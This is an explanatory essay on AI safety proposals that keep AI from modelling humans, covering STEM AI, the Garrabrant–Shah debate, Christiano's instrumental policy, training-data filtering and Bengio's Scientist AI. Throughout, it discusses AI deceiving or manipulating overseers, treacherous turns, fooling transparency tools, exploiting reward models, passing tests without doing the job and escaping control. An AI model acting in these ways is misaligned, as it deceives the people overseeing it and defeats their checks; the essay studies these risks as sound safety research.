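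A reader of the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suspected that good science requires a human perspective. If so, a STEM AI would either model people, which it is meant to avoid, or be bad at science. The objection has some merit, because very few of the infinitely many theorems are interesting, and mathematicians learn which ones are worth proving partly from each other. But a STEM AI's users could choose the problems for it.

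Another reader graded the eleven proposals on how far to trust the resulting AI in unfamiliar situations and on how much power it would give its owners. STEM AI got a medium grade for trust and a low grade for power, and only microscope AI was graded higher on trust or lower on power. These grades are one person's impressions, but they describe well the tradeoff of giving up power for trust.

### Faster technology without safer AI

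The drawback of STEM AI that Hubinger stressed most is that it can't help to align its successors, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI's safety comes from not doing so. Such help is one of the main reasons to want a first advanced AI, and STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't provide it.

A STEM AI's inventions would also be available to developers who take less care. If it designed a chip that did the same calculations for a tenth of the price, a training run that used to cost a billion dollars would cost a hundred million, and many more companies could afford one without knowing any more about how to make the result safe. Hubinger warned that this could create a "vulnerable world", Nick Bostrom's term for a state of technology in which catastrophe is likely unless people take exceptional steps to prevent it.

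He suggested that developers could focus on technology that helps with alignment, such as running scanned human brains as computer programs, but he was quite unsure whether this was possible or would help much. Arbital's example of a pivotal act relies on the same technology.

After Garrabrant and Shah's conversation in 2021, an audience member asked whether a STEM AI could at least work on the more mathematical parts of alignment, such as the theory of how an ideal agent makes decisions. He also pointed out that an AI that understands agents in general might attack whoever is running its sandbox without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found an AI that thinks about agents less frightening than one that thinks about humans, but still frightening. Shah thought that a developer who wanted to exclude the reasoning behind a betrayal should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. That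 would rule out a good deal of alignment theory, so Hubinger's objection applies even to the parts that don't mention people.

### What an overseer can tell apart

Garrabrant and Shah held their conversation on 28 February 2021. The moderator was Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Bensinger published the transcript that August. Garrabrant said at the start that he felt he had not argued the case well, and that his reasons had recently changed.

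*Thoughts on Human Models* had described modelling people as close to manipulating them, in the sense that a small change could turn one into the other. Garrabrant still believed this in 2021, but he had come to think it matters more that the two are hard to tell apart when someone looks inside a system.

Two AIs could each write a report for a minister about a cracked dam. Both predict which words she will understand, what she will worry about and where she will stop reading. One uses these predictions to make the danger clear to her, and the other to make sure she misses it. Nearly all the computation could be the same in both. A third AI, which calculates the water pressure on the crack, doesn't need to predict anything about the minister, so any computation about her would be unexpected.

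An overseer could therefore follow a simple rule of stopping the third AI if it starts to think about people. The rule forbids many harmless thoughts, but an overseer has some chance of detecting when the AI breaks it. Garrabrant guessed that after 20 years of serious effort researchers might be able to distinguish superhuman thinking about physics from thinking about humans. But he saw no hope that they could tell whether an AI was trying to manipulate its overseer or using its knowledge of people legitimately.

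Garrabrant's new argument concerns examining the AI's reasoning before it has produced anything, whereas an independent audit examines a finished product, such as a transit plan. The argument also depends on tools that did not exist in 2021. Until somebody builds them, a developer can keep an AI from thinking about people only by controlling what it learns, and can't look inside the AI to check whether that worked.

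Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder when the task is close to manipulation. He was simply much more hopeful about oversight, including:

- searching on purpose for situations in which an AI misbehaves
- checking whether it has an internal signal that becomes active when it deceives
- asking what it would have done in other circumstances

He also had some hope that training usually produces the behaviour its designers intended, though he asked the audience not to quote him on that without the many caveats.

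MIRI researchers discussed related questions in writing over the next three days. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had drafted a proposal to practise alignment on existing AI models. She wanted researchers to take a model that seemed able to outperform some people at a task that is hard to score, and get it to perform at its full ability. Her main example was getting GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could.

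Cotra assumed that people would eventually have to supervise, or find good reasons to trust, AI that was better than almost everyone at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that it would be better to aim for an AI that was superhuman at engineering and worse than humans at modelling and manipulating people, if that was possible. Cotra accepted the point and added a footnote saying that such an AI could be really good if people could use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects. But her own programme favoured tasks that needed human feedback. She thought that if a model could become superhuman at a task without any, the task was probably too easy to specify to be worth practising on.

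Yudkowsky also commented on a human feedback experiment that Cotra suggested, in which people without much expertise would train a model and experts would then check whether it had learned to do the job properly or only to please its trainers. He liked the experiment but worried about what people would conclude from it, because the method might work only while the AI is too weak to model human psychology in detail. He wanted researchers to state conditions like this one explicitly whenever they reported a success.

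Yudkowsky and Hubinger both thought the biggest problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that if this was still true of superhuman AI, everyone would die. Hubinger called transparency for language models the most valuable direction in standard machine learning research. They shared Garrabrant's premise that safety depends on seeing inside the system, although their comments were mostly about a model that had learned from human text.

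### Three linked claims

Garrabrant's practical case combined three claims. Developers might be able to build a very capable AI that works only on problems like those in physics. Such an AI might be safer than one that models people, and it might be enough to save the world, roughly what Arbital called a pivotal act. He gave a moderate probability to its being safer and a small but not negligible one to its being enough, but he thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

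Shah said he was more pessimistic about each claim, but not by much. Small differences add up when a plan needs every claim to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that Garrabrant's probabilities were 50%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the claims before it are true. Together they give

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%

If Shah's probabilities were each a quarter lower, his total would be about 2.5%.

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about the alternative, mainly iterated amplification, in which an AI learns from a person who has AI helpers. A plan with a 6% chance of success is a poor choice if the alternative has a 60% chance, but an excellent one if the alternative has a 1% chance. Garrabrant knew of no plan that he thought was likely to work, but Shah did and wanted to put the effort there.

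At one point Shah estimated that the plan based on amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the plan without human models, which puts the latter below 1%. This seems inconsistent with his being only slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant on each claim, unless he was also counting the chance that anyone would carry out the plan. A commenter on the transcript asked why companies would use any of these methods if a cheaper one gave better results. Shah replied that both men knew about those incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant would say that the default outcome was disaster, so any plan would involve some hard step.

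Garrabrant's best argument was that the two approaches could fail for different reasons, so working on both gives people two chances to succeed. This holds whichever approach is more likely to work. He also thought researchers knew less about the risks of AI without human models, and that those risks might be lower than they looked.

The audience found it hardest to believe that such an AI would be enough. Steven Byrnes said that an AI unable to deal with people seemed uncompetitive and unable to solve alignment, and asked for a plausible story in which it helped. Garrabrant suggested using it to invent brain scanning and very powerful computers, and then running what Paul Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. If each person passes on ten smaller questions and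 this happens six times over, the answer draws on 1,111,111 people. Amplification trains an AI to imitate something like this. With scanned brains and enough computing power, people could run HCH itself instead, which Garrabrant thought would be a lot safer.

He did not present this as a realistic plan. He also described an imaginary universe in which cracking a single code unlocks unlimited computing power, and an AI could save the world by doing only computer science. He argued that whether science alone is enough depends on facts about physics that nobody had established for the real universe.

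Ben Pace, who ran the question session, thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to gain great influence. Shah found this hard to imagine for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Another participant, Donald Hobson, couldn't see how to take over the world even with a magic map that destroyed any city he touched on it. Joe Collman raised the more basic problem that someone who had taken over the world would still need to know how to make AI safe.

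Collman also worried that if you asked HCH whether it likes bananas, a conscientious person inside might ignore the question and use their enormous resources to tell you how to save lives. Garrabrant answered that he would choose people who follow instructions, and that most parts of such a system would see that they help most by doing their own small job. The plan is still odd, because an AI kept ignorant of people would build a machine made entirely of them, and its users would have to judge whether to trust that machine.

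### The task and the feedback

Shah's main claim at the start of the conversation was that how much an AI models people depends mostly on what its users want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Iterated amplification relies on human judgement throughout, but he thought developers could use it to build an extremely capable physics AI that knew little about humans. If he was right, a developer could avoid dangerous human models by choosing the right tasks, without giving up the best-known safety methods.

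Garrabrant agreed that a system's task strongly affects whether it drifts into manipulation on its own. He was less sure about feedback. Perhaps people have a general skill for solving differential equations that has nothing to do with being human but that they can't write as code. An AI that learned only this skill from them would learn nothing about people in particular. But in amplification, people also oversee how the AI works, and Garrabrant suspected that this oversight would teach the AI much more about them.

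Shah made the point more precise by distinguishing feedback on results from feedback on process. Feedback on results alone can be almost independent of people. For example, a simulation can test whether a bridge design holds 40 tonnes. Process-level feedback also covers how the AI reached its result. An engineer might say that a calculation is correct but hard to follow, or that a shortcut looks risky. Such feedback probably always contains some trace of human habits and opinions, so the AI will learn about people from it.

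Shah conceded that he had not appreciated this point when the conversation began and had been making a stronger claim. He suggested that process-level feedback might multiply the amount of human information in a physics AI by ten, but add only 1% to the amount in a sales or marketing AI. He made up these numbers to illustrate the idea.

The numbers are compatible with process-level feedback adding roughly the same amount of information about people in both cases. Suppose a physics AI learns 1,000 bits about people from its task, and a sales AI learns a million. If feedback increases the physics AI's total tenfold, it adds 9,000 bits. If it increases the sales AI's total by one per cent, it adds 10,000. The feedback makes a big difference to the physics AI only because it started with so little, and the sales AI would still have about a hundred times as much information about people. Garrabrant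 thought that even a small amount of extra information might bring a system somewhat closer to manipulation, presumably because the information is about the people checking the AI.

Developers can use amplification or debate without process-level feedback, by having people or a program judge only the results. But both men thought this removes most of the reason for using these methods. Two AIs that debate for a score, with nobody assessing their arguments, are playing a competitive game, as AlphaZero does.

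Shah explained the purpose in the exchange over Cotra's proposal. If whoever gives the feedback can see how a model reasons, they can select models that get the right answer for the right reason, and he hoped this would weed out treacherous ones. Cotra was wary because a model trained to look good under a transparency tool may learn to fool it. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable while only the training algorithm, which is fairly dumb, was working against the tool, but that if the model itself was trying to trick the tool, the developers had already lost.

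The disagreement is therefore about a safety measure that weakens another. Process-level feedback may prevent bad reasoning, but it also gives the AI information about its overseers. This hardly matters for an AI used in sales, which already has plenty of information about people, but the developer of an AI for physics has to choose between giving this feedback and limiting what the AI learns about people.

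Late in the question session, Garrabrant complicated his own position. He thought that amplification, done properly, should work almost as well with well-meaning aliens in place of the humans, because the humans' job is to break a physics problem into pieces, not to supply human values. If that is right, a physics AI might learn to reason from people who follow strict procedures while learning relatively little about the people themselves. He had warned earlier that he and Shah might both have failed to present the strongest version of amplification.

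They also disagreed about what developers would have done without safety researchers. Garrabrant thought that the field would have gone on solving problems in its usual way, which was closer to what he was advocating, and that safety research had pushed it towards human models. Shah replied that people would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is so much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded that this was probably right. However, as Cotra mentioned, Christiano, a safety researcher, had started the work on human feedback at OpenAI, so the history is less clear than Garrabrant's concession suggests.

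Shah ended the conversation slightly more interested in AI without human models, but he still would not have put resources into it. He did favour steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which he considered largely separate from technical research. Such steering requires much less of developers than a ban on human models.

### Reasoning learned without people

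An audience member asked how anyone would build an AI that didn't model humans, when the usual method was to train a neural network on a huge amount of data, such as all the videos on YouTube. Garrabrant answered that an AI could perhaps learn mathematics or physics through self-play, much as AlphaZero learned Go, with a simulated world in place of the board.

Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It learned largely from shapes that biologists had measured in the laboratory, so a prediction could be right or wrong regardless of whether anyone approved of it. He took it as proof that AI can sometimes do excellent scientific work without models of humans. But AlphaFold answers only one kind of question, and Shah would have bet that this kind of training would not produce an AI that reasons well about science in general.

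Hobson noticed that the successful cases are problems a computer with unlimited time could solve by brute force. It could solve Go by trying every possible game, and the self-play program is a shortcut to the same end. To use the method on a brain scanner, someone would first have to state the problem so exactly that a computer could check any answer. Garrabrant thought it might be possible to turn the building of a quantum computer into a set of mathematical questions, but he admitted that this was extremely hard. The people writing those questions would still have to solve the specification problem.

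Shah also worried that learning to reason from scratch would take too many resources. Humans acquired general reasoning through evolution, and something like evolution might be needed to produce it again without copying from people. He thought it would almost always be easier to learn from humans. The AI systems that have since gone furthest in mathematics started from human text. Garrabrant was less sure that humans have so much to teach. He thought designers could use their own ideas about good decision-making without putting much information about people into the system.

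Garrabrant himself pointed out that this kind of learning also has a safety risk. A process like evolution searches an enormous space of ways to think. The system it finds may reason in an alien way that its makers can't follow, and it may contain parts with goals of their own. Shah summarized this as reasoning that could turn out wild because nobody had given feedback on it. Garrabrant wondered whether this was obviously the larger of the two risks. He thought they were too different to compare directly, and that researchers should try to reduce both.

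Yudkowsky made a related point about Go that week. Cotra had written that Go posed no real alignment problem, because the rules provide a perfect training signal. Yudkowsky answered that a signal nobody can corrupt solves only part of the problem. A system trained without limit on noughts and crosses will soon play perfectly and stop improving, which is harmless. Real-world problems have no such ceiling, so whatever is inside the system can keep getting smarter. Go might resemble either case, because some training methods might produce only a perfect Go player, while others might produce a dangerous agent that plays Go.

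This limits what we can conclude from AlphaZero and AlphaFold. They are evidence that an AI can be useful with almost no information about people, but they are safe at least partly because they are narrow. A self-taught AI that could do science in general would also have almost no information about people, but it might pursue ambitious goals.

### When the AI gets much smarter

Shah thought STEM AI would be less risky for systems somewhat smarter than people, because an AI that knows nothing about humans is unlikely to carry out a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. For far more intelligent systems, he was much more afraid of STEM AI than of the alternative.

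If the system has goals, it may seek more resources. To get them, it has to learn about the outside world, including people, and a system that quick might become an expert on them before anyone noticed. Its ignorance would then no longer protect anyone, and there would be no other safeguard, because nobody had trained it to care what people want. Shah said that with amplification there was at least a hope that developers had trained the AI to really try to help.

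Garrabrant did not dispute this. He never wanted people to rely on such systems forever, because human values eventually have to shape the future. The plan was to postpone that problem until people had better tools for it. Shah was happy with that and dropped the objection.

His worry still suggests limiting such a system's ability as well as its knowledge. Those two limits are in tension with Garrabrant's claim that a STEM AI would be enough, because a system that can invent brain scanning and giant computers may be well past the level at which Shah thought ignorance was protective. Neither man felt able to say how intelligent it would have to be.

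### Hiding people during training

Christiano considered a narrower use for keeping AI ignorant of humans that June, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what its trainers would say instead of learning to answer honestly. He called this prediction the instrumental policy, and he feared it might be easier to learn than honest answering.

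An AI at a chemical plant might read a hundred sensors, while the people who grade its answers see only one pressure gauge. They ask it whether a tank is safe. As long as the gauge works, an AI that answers honestly and one that predicts what the people will say give the same answer, so training rewards both equally. If the gauge sticks at a normal reading when the tank is about to burst, the honest AI warns them, but the other says that everything is fine.

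An AI that knew too little about people couldn't predict their answers, so it might have to answer honestly instead. Christiano tested this idea against two ways an AI could go wrong. In one, the AI already has a model of people for some other purpose and reuses it to answer questions. This could not happen if the AI had no information about people, but he thought some would inevitably leak. The AI would learn from the gauge alone that people care about pressure and measure it in one place. It could combine such details into something between answering honestly and predicting what people would say. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be fine, though he would be quite uncomfortable relying on that.

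The other way is translation. The AI works out how its trainers picture the plant, then converts what it knows into their picture, including their mistaken belief about the tank. Hiding information about people doesn't prevent this, because the AI can infer the picture from the trainers' answers alone, and it has to see those answers to be trained on them.

Christiano also objected to all methods that depend on avoiding human models. Security experts distrust systems that are secure only while attackers don't know how they work, and he saw the same weakness in hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting more sophisticated. He preferred to make the training process too complicated to predict by adding other AI systems to it. That complexity could grow along with the AI, which is more like giving the defender a secret key or a faster computer.

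He concluded that hiding information was probably not a good solution, and he strongly preferred methods that work even if the AI understands people and its own training well. But he acknowledged that it did defeat the particular arguments that had made the problem look so hard. He wrote, "I'm not nearly that desperate yet," but said he might come back to it if everything else failed.

His objection about translation applies to AI that learns from human answers, so it does not apply to a system like AlphaFold, which learns from measured results. His general objection does apply to AlphaFold. It is close to Shah's worry about very intelligent systems, since he and Shah both expect a system's ignorance of humans to lessen as its ability grows.

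### Testing for knowledge of people

Both Garrabrant's plan and Christiano's would be easier to trust if developers could test whether a model had learned about people. Garrabrant mentioned a technique from credit scoring that roughly shows how such a test might work. A bank that wants a network to score borrowers without using their race trains a second network, the adversary, to predict each borrower's race from the last stage of the first network's calculations. The bank then adjusts the first network until the adversary's predictions are no better than chance.

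Applying this to knowledge of people is much harder, for a reason raised in the discussion of Christiano's post. The adversary's success is evidence about what the model knows only if the adversary didn't already know the answer. Race varies between borrowers, so the adversary has to find it out each time, but human psychology is the same in every case. An adversary trained to answer questions about it could simply learn the answers itself, without getting anything from the model. Repeating the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of humans would solve this, but nobody can do that. Developers could instead give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn psychology by itself, but then the model might easily hide what it knew.

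Garrabrant ran into the same obstacle in theory. He had talked about checking for mutual information between a model and people, but he did not think the ordinary measure was the right one. It is too hard to compute, and physical facts unrelated to psychology could also produce some overlap. He said the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet invented.

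## Abilities learned from human text, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 Garrabrant hoped that an AI might learn physics or mathematics through something like self-play. Developers instead trained larger and larger models on human writing, and in September 2026 a general model from OpenAI settled a famous problem in mathematics. Increasingly few developers were trying to build AI without models of humans.

### Behaviorism in an emergency plan

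Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2022 in a work of fiction. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he mentioned that he was writing a list of design principles for the story. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, the inhabitants of the story's world have plans to create a limited AI in an emergency, with every safeguard they have thought of. A reader reproduced the list in a forum post, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*.

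One of its roughly fifteen principles, behaviorism, is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". The main reasons, which Arbital had already given, concern hostile alien minds and mind crime. Several other principles should make these problems survivable, but an AI that never models minds avoids the problems altogether.

The list contains much less about the danger that most worried Kumar and Garrabrant, which was that an AI would learn what its reviewers like. It allows the AI some simple model of its operators. A related principle, "domaining", requires the AI to keep that model out of its other work, so that it doesn't think about the operators while designing a molecular machine.

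Another principle, conceptual legibility, is hard to combine with behaviorism. In 2012 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that an AI would need to model its user to explain a plan that nobody could follow. The list calls this obviously dangerous and prefers an AI that thinks in concepts close to its operators' own, so that the operators can read its thoughts directly. Today's models do much of their visible reasoning in ordinary language, which helps with legibility, but they learned that language from people describing their beliefs and feelings. A model trained without human writing would come closer to behaviorism but would probably be much harder to read.

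Steven Byrnes told Garrabrant in 2021 that an AI unable to deal with people seemed uncompetitive. The next year he began a series of posts on AI that learns the way a brain does. In it he considered an AI mathematician that knows nothing about the real world, including that people exist. He expected some information to leak in anyway, since the AI could study how it was built and guess that somebody had built it. But his main objection was that he didn't know what to do with such a system. It might produce a lot of interesting proofs while another group built a dangerous AI that did understand the world.

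### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is probably where a science-only AI, which knows nothing about people, has the best chance of keeping up with general models. A computer can check a formal proof without human judgment.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, where the motion stops being smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with the proof. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had chosen the same equations in 2012 for an imaginary oracle that could do little else, but a general model produced the proof first. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company tried the system on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The system's agents found the proof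 about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Little is publicly known about how OpenAI trained the internal model that found the proof. GPT‑6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version, had learned from a lot of human text. The internal model very probably had too, since OpenAI builds its models this way and nothing suggests this one was an exception.

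There is a dispute over how much the Navier–Stokes proof drew on the work of particular people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training.

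The proof doesn't show that a science-only system would have failed, because OpenAI didn't compare its system with one of similar size and budget trained only on science. Whether one would have failed may also depend on what "science-only" means. Hubinger's STEM AI could presumably read mathematics papers, which contain most of what a mathematician needs and relatively little about how to flatter a reviewer. A stricter version would use no human writing. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is encouraging for the stricter version. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems after learning from about 100 million computer-generated examples. But olympiad geometry has a small formal language in which a program can generate endless true statements, and it is unclear whether the method would extend to something like fluid equations.

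The proof weakens the economic case for a science-only model. A company can sell a general model to programmers, lawyers and schools and also use it for mathematics, whereas a science-only model has to earn back its cost from science. A developer might have accepted that limit to have the best model for proofs, but OpenAI's success with a general model makes that advantage look doubtful.

Leaving out human models also does little for audits in mathematics. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so a proof it accepts is as trustworthy from an AI that understands people as from one that doesn't. People still have to read the statement to see exactly what the AI has proved, but that takes much less reading than reviewing a transit plan. The argument from audits is therefore weakest in mathematics, where an AI without human models is easiest to imagine.

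### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now do a lot of their training in mathematics and programming without asking people what they think of the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a particularly simple case in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The further training repeats these steps:

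1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r. It compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also checks that the reasoning is laid out in the required format.
3. Each answer i gets a score that depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

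4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0 (ignoring the format check), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over many rounds of this training, the model's success rate on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

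The reward at this stage works like the result of a game in AlphaZero's training. It doesn't predict what a person would like, so it doesn't train the model to please a reviewer. DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model partly because it had found that a model in training may learn to exploit one.

But the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. An untrained network that wrote random tokens would practically never solve a competition problem, so it would never start to improve. AlphaZero could start from random moves because even a badly played game of Go has a winner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could solve some problems at the start because it had already learned from human text, and after this training it still had whatever it had learned about people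 from that text.

DeepSeek also brought human preferences back into training later. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, a mild example of what Shah had feared would happen when nobody gives feedback on reasoning. For the version it released for general use, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. It also used learned reward models to make the answers more helpful and less harmful. In Shah's terms, the company started with feedback on results and then added some feedback on process, because people wanted to follow what the model was doing.

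Training on checked answers therefore gives developers part of what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. It removes one reason for a system to use its knowledge of people, but the system keeps that knowledge. The method works only where a program can check the answers, and a program, like a person, can accept bad ones, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

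A developer who wants the benefits of human text could try to remove only the dangerous parts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They were mainly worried about models that anyone can download and alter, because a few hundred steps of further training or fewer had been enough to remove earlier safeguards from such models.

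They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

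The test used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original questions were easy to game (choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time), so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version and showed no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

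The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, filtering held up much better than other safeguards. One of those, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, and its effect quickly wore off even when the further training had nothing to do with biology.

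However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards held up when the models were both trained further and given an abstract.

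O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' knowledge. The result is discouraging for the idea of protecting an AI's makers by telling it false things about them.

None of the filtering experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, including their own, was designed to remove knowledge of human psychology. Doing so would be much harder than removing weapons-related biology, which appears in a small share of documents and has its own vocabulary. Almost everything people write contains some knowledge of people, so a filter that caught all of it would leave very little text. For example, a recipe shows what people enjoy, and an argument about parking shows what makes them angry.

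A more modest filter might remove books on persuasion, records of negotiations and anything about how people inspect AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, a developer might be able to keep a model from learning that planning inspectors rarely read past page 20, but would have more trouble removing a general habit of telling people what they want to hear.

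The experiment with abstracts suggests a further problem, because an AI that does useful work will read about the people it works for. The transit planner will probably see the reviewers' comments on its last design. This may be less serious than it sounds, since each abstract contained the answer to its question, while reviewers' comments only hint at what the reviewers overlook. Working out the rest might require the background knowledge that the filter removed, but the experiment was on biology, so it can't show whether this is true.

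Some also argue that such filtering could do harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025, in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained with it. The researchers suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. For example, a criminal would probably find it easier to fool an assistant that had never read about confidence tricks, even though that assistant might be worse at running one.

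### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has proposed Scientist AI, a design that keeps models of people but tries to prevent the AI from acting like a person (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Bengio and his colleagues partly agree with the case against learning from human text, because people have goals, want to survive and sometimes lie, and a system that learns to continue their writing learns to imitate all of this. But they think the problem is imitating people rather than understanding them.

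The Scientist AI proposal rests on the argument that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Leaving out models of humans is a way to limit intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and to affect the world only through the probabilities it gives in answer to questions.

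Scientist AI's design depends on distinguishing what people say from what is true. If the training data include an inspector's report that a bridge is sound, an ordinary language model learns to write such reports. Scientist AI would record that this inspector wrote this sentence on this date, and would treat the bridge's condition as an unknown that might explain the report. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics enter the data as facts, according to *The Case for Scientist AI* from LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea.

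Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the mathematics. The central part of the system, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training should bring this close to

Pₙ(y | x)

which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give y after starting from a fixed prior and taking account of all n records in the data.

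A good estimate of this kind needs a good model of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of bridges are sound, and that inspectors call 95% of sound bridges and 30% of unsound ones sound. After a favourable report, the probability that the bridge is sound is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 97%

If the Predictor also takes into account that the builder is paying this inspector, and that inspectors in that position approve 90% of unsound bridges, the probability falls to about 90%. The Predictor has to model the inspector's motives to correct for them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an honest Predictor would model other people's planning and deception.

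By Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, Scientist AI would be full of human models. Its protection comes from a requirement called consequence-invariance. Training compares the Predictor's probabilities only with a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for anything that happens after somebody reads an answer. The Predictor can predict that an answer would calm the mayor, but training has never rewarded it for choosing an answer for that effect. The counterfactual oracle had much the same purpose, and the 2025 paper likewise suggests asking for predictions about a world where the AI does not exist.

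Before the system releases an answer, it also uses the Predictor to estimate the chance p₁ that doing so would lead to some listed harm, and the chance p₀ of the same harm if it says nothing. It withholds the answer if

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

for a threshold α that its operators choose. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, where the system puts the risk of harm from answering at 30%. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the left side would be about 3.7, which means that answering raises the odds of harm about 42 times. To calculate this, the Predictor has to guess what the user will do with the recipe, so a human model is part of the safety system, much as Drexler had proposed in 2019.

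Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. If a disaster needed 20 particular errors, and each had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But the errors might not be independent. A Predictor that had somehow acquired a goal could make all 20 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing in the training rewards such a goal, so it could arise only by accident. This seems right about the reward, but Kumar and Garrabrant had worried that planners could appear inside a system because it predicts people who plan. A Predictor that models human deception in detail would create many opportunities for such planners to appear.

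The proof has other limits, which the paper acknowledges. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but does not give a finished method. This sorting matters because Christiano's problem from 2021 could return here. If a question about the tank at the chemical plant is phrased as a fact, the Predictor might still have learned to report what people would record as a fact. Bengio and colleagues require the meaning of such a statement to come from the whole pattern of evidence and not just its wording, but it is not yet known whether training can achieve that.

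Scientist AI differs most from an AI without human models in how it could be misused. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a user could have it develop propaganda tailored to particular voters. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. Both need only a fairly simple program around the Predictor. This is what Kumar and Garrabrant meant when they called human modelling close to manipulation. Bengio and colleagues would rely on the check before release, along with laws and treaties, to stop such misuse.

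The same paper contains a proposal closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's. Developers could have a general AI with no goals write training material on one subject, then use it to train a narrow AI. If they chose the subject carefully, the narrow AI would have no expertise in persuasion or hacking. It could be far better than people at, say, designing batteries, and still be unable to escape by itself. Drexler's 2015 plan also used a capable AI to produce an ignorant specialist, but he had to assume that the capable AI might be untrustworthy. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow AIs with goals of their own might combine their skills, or that one of them might find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

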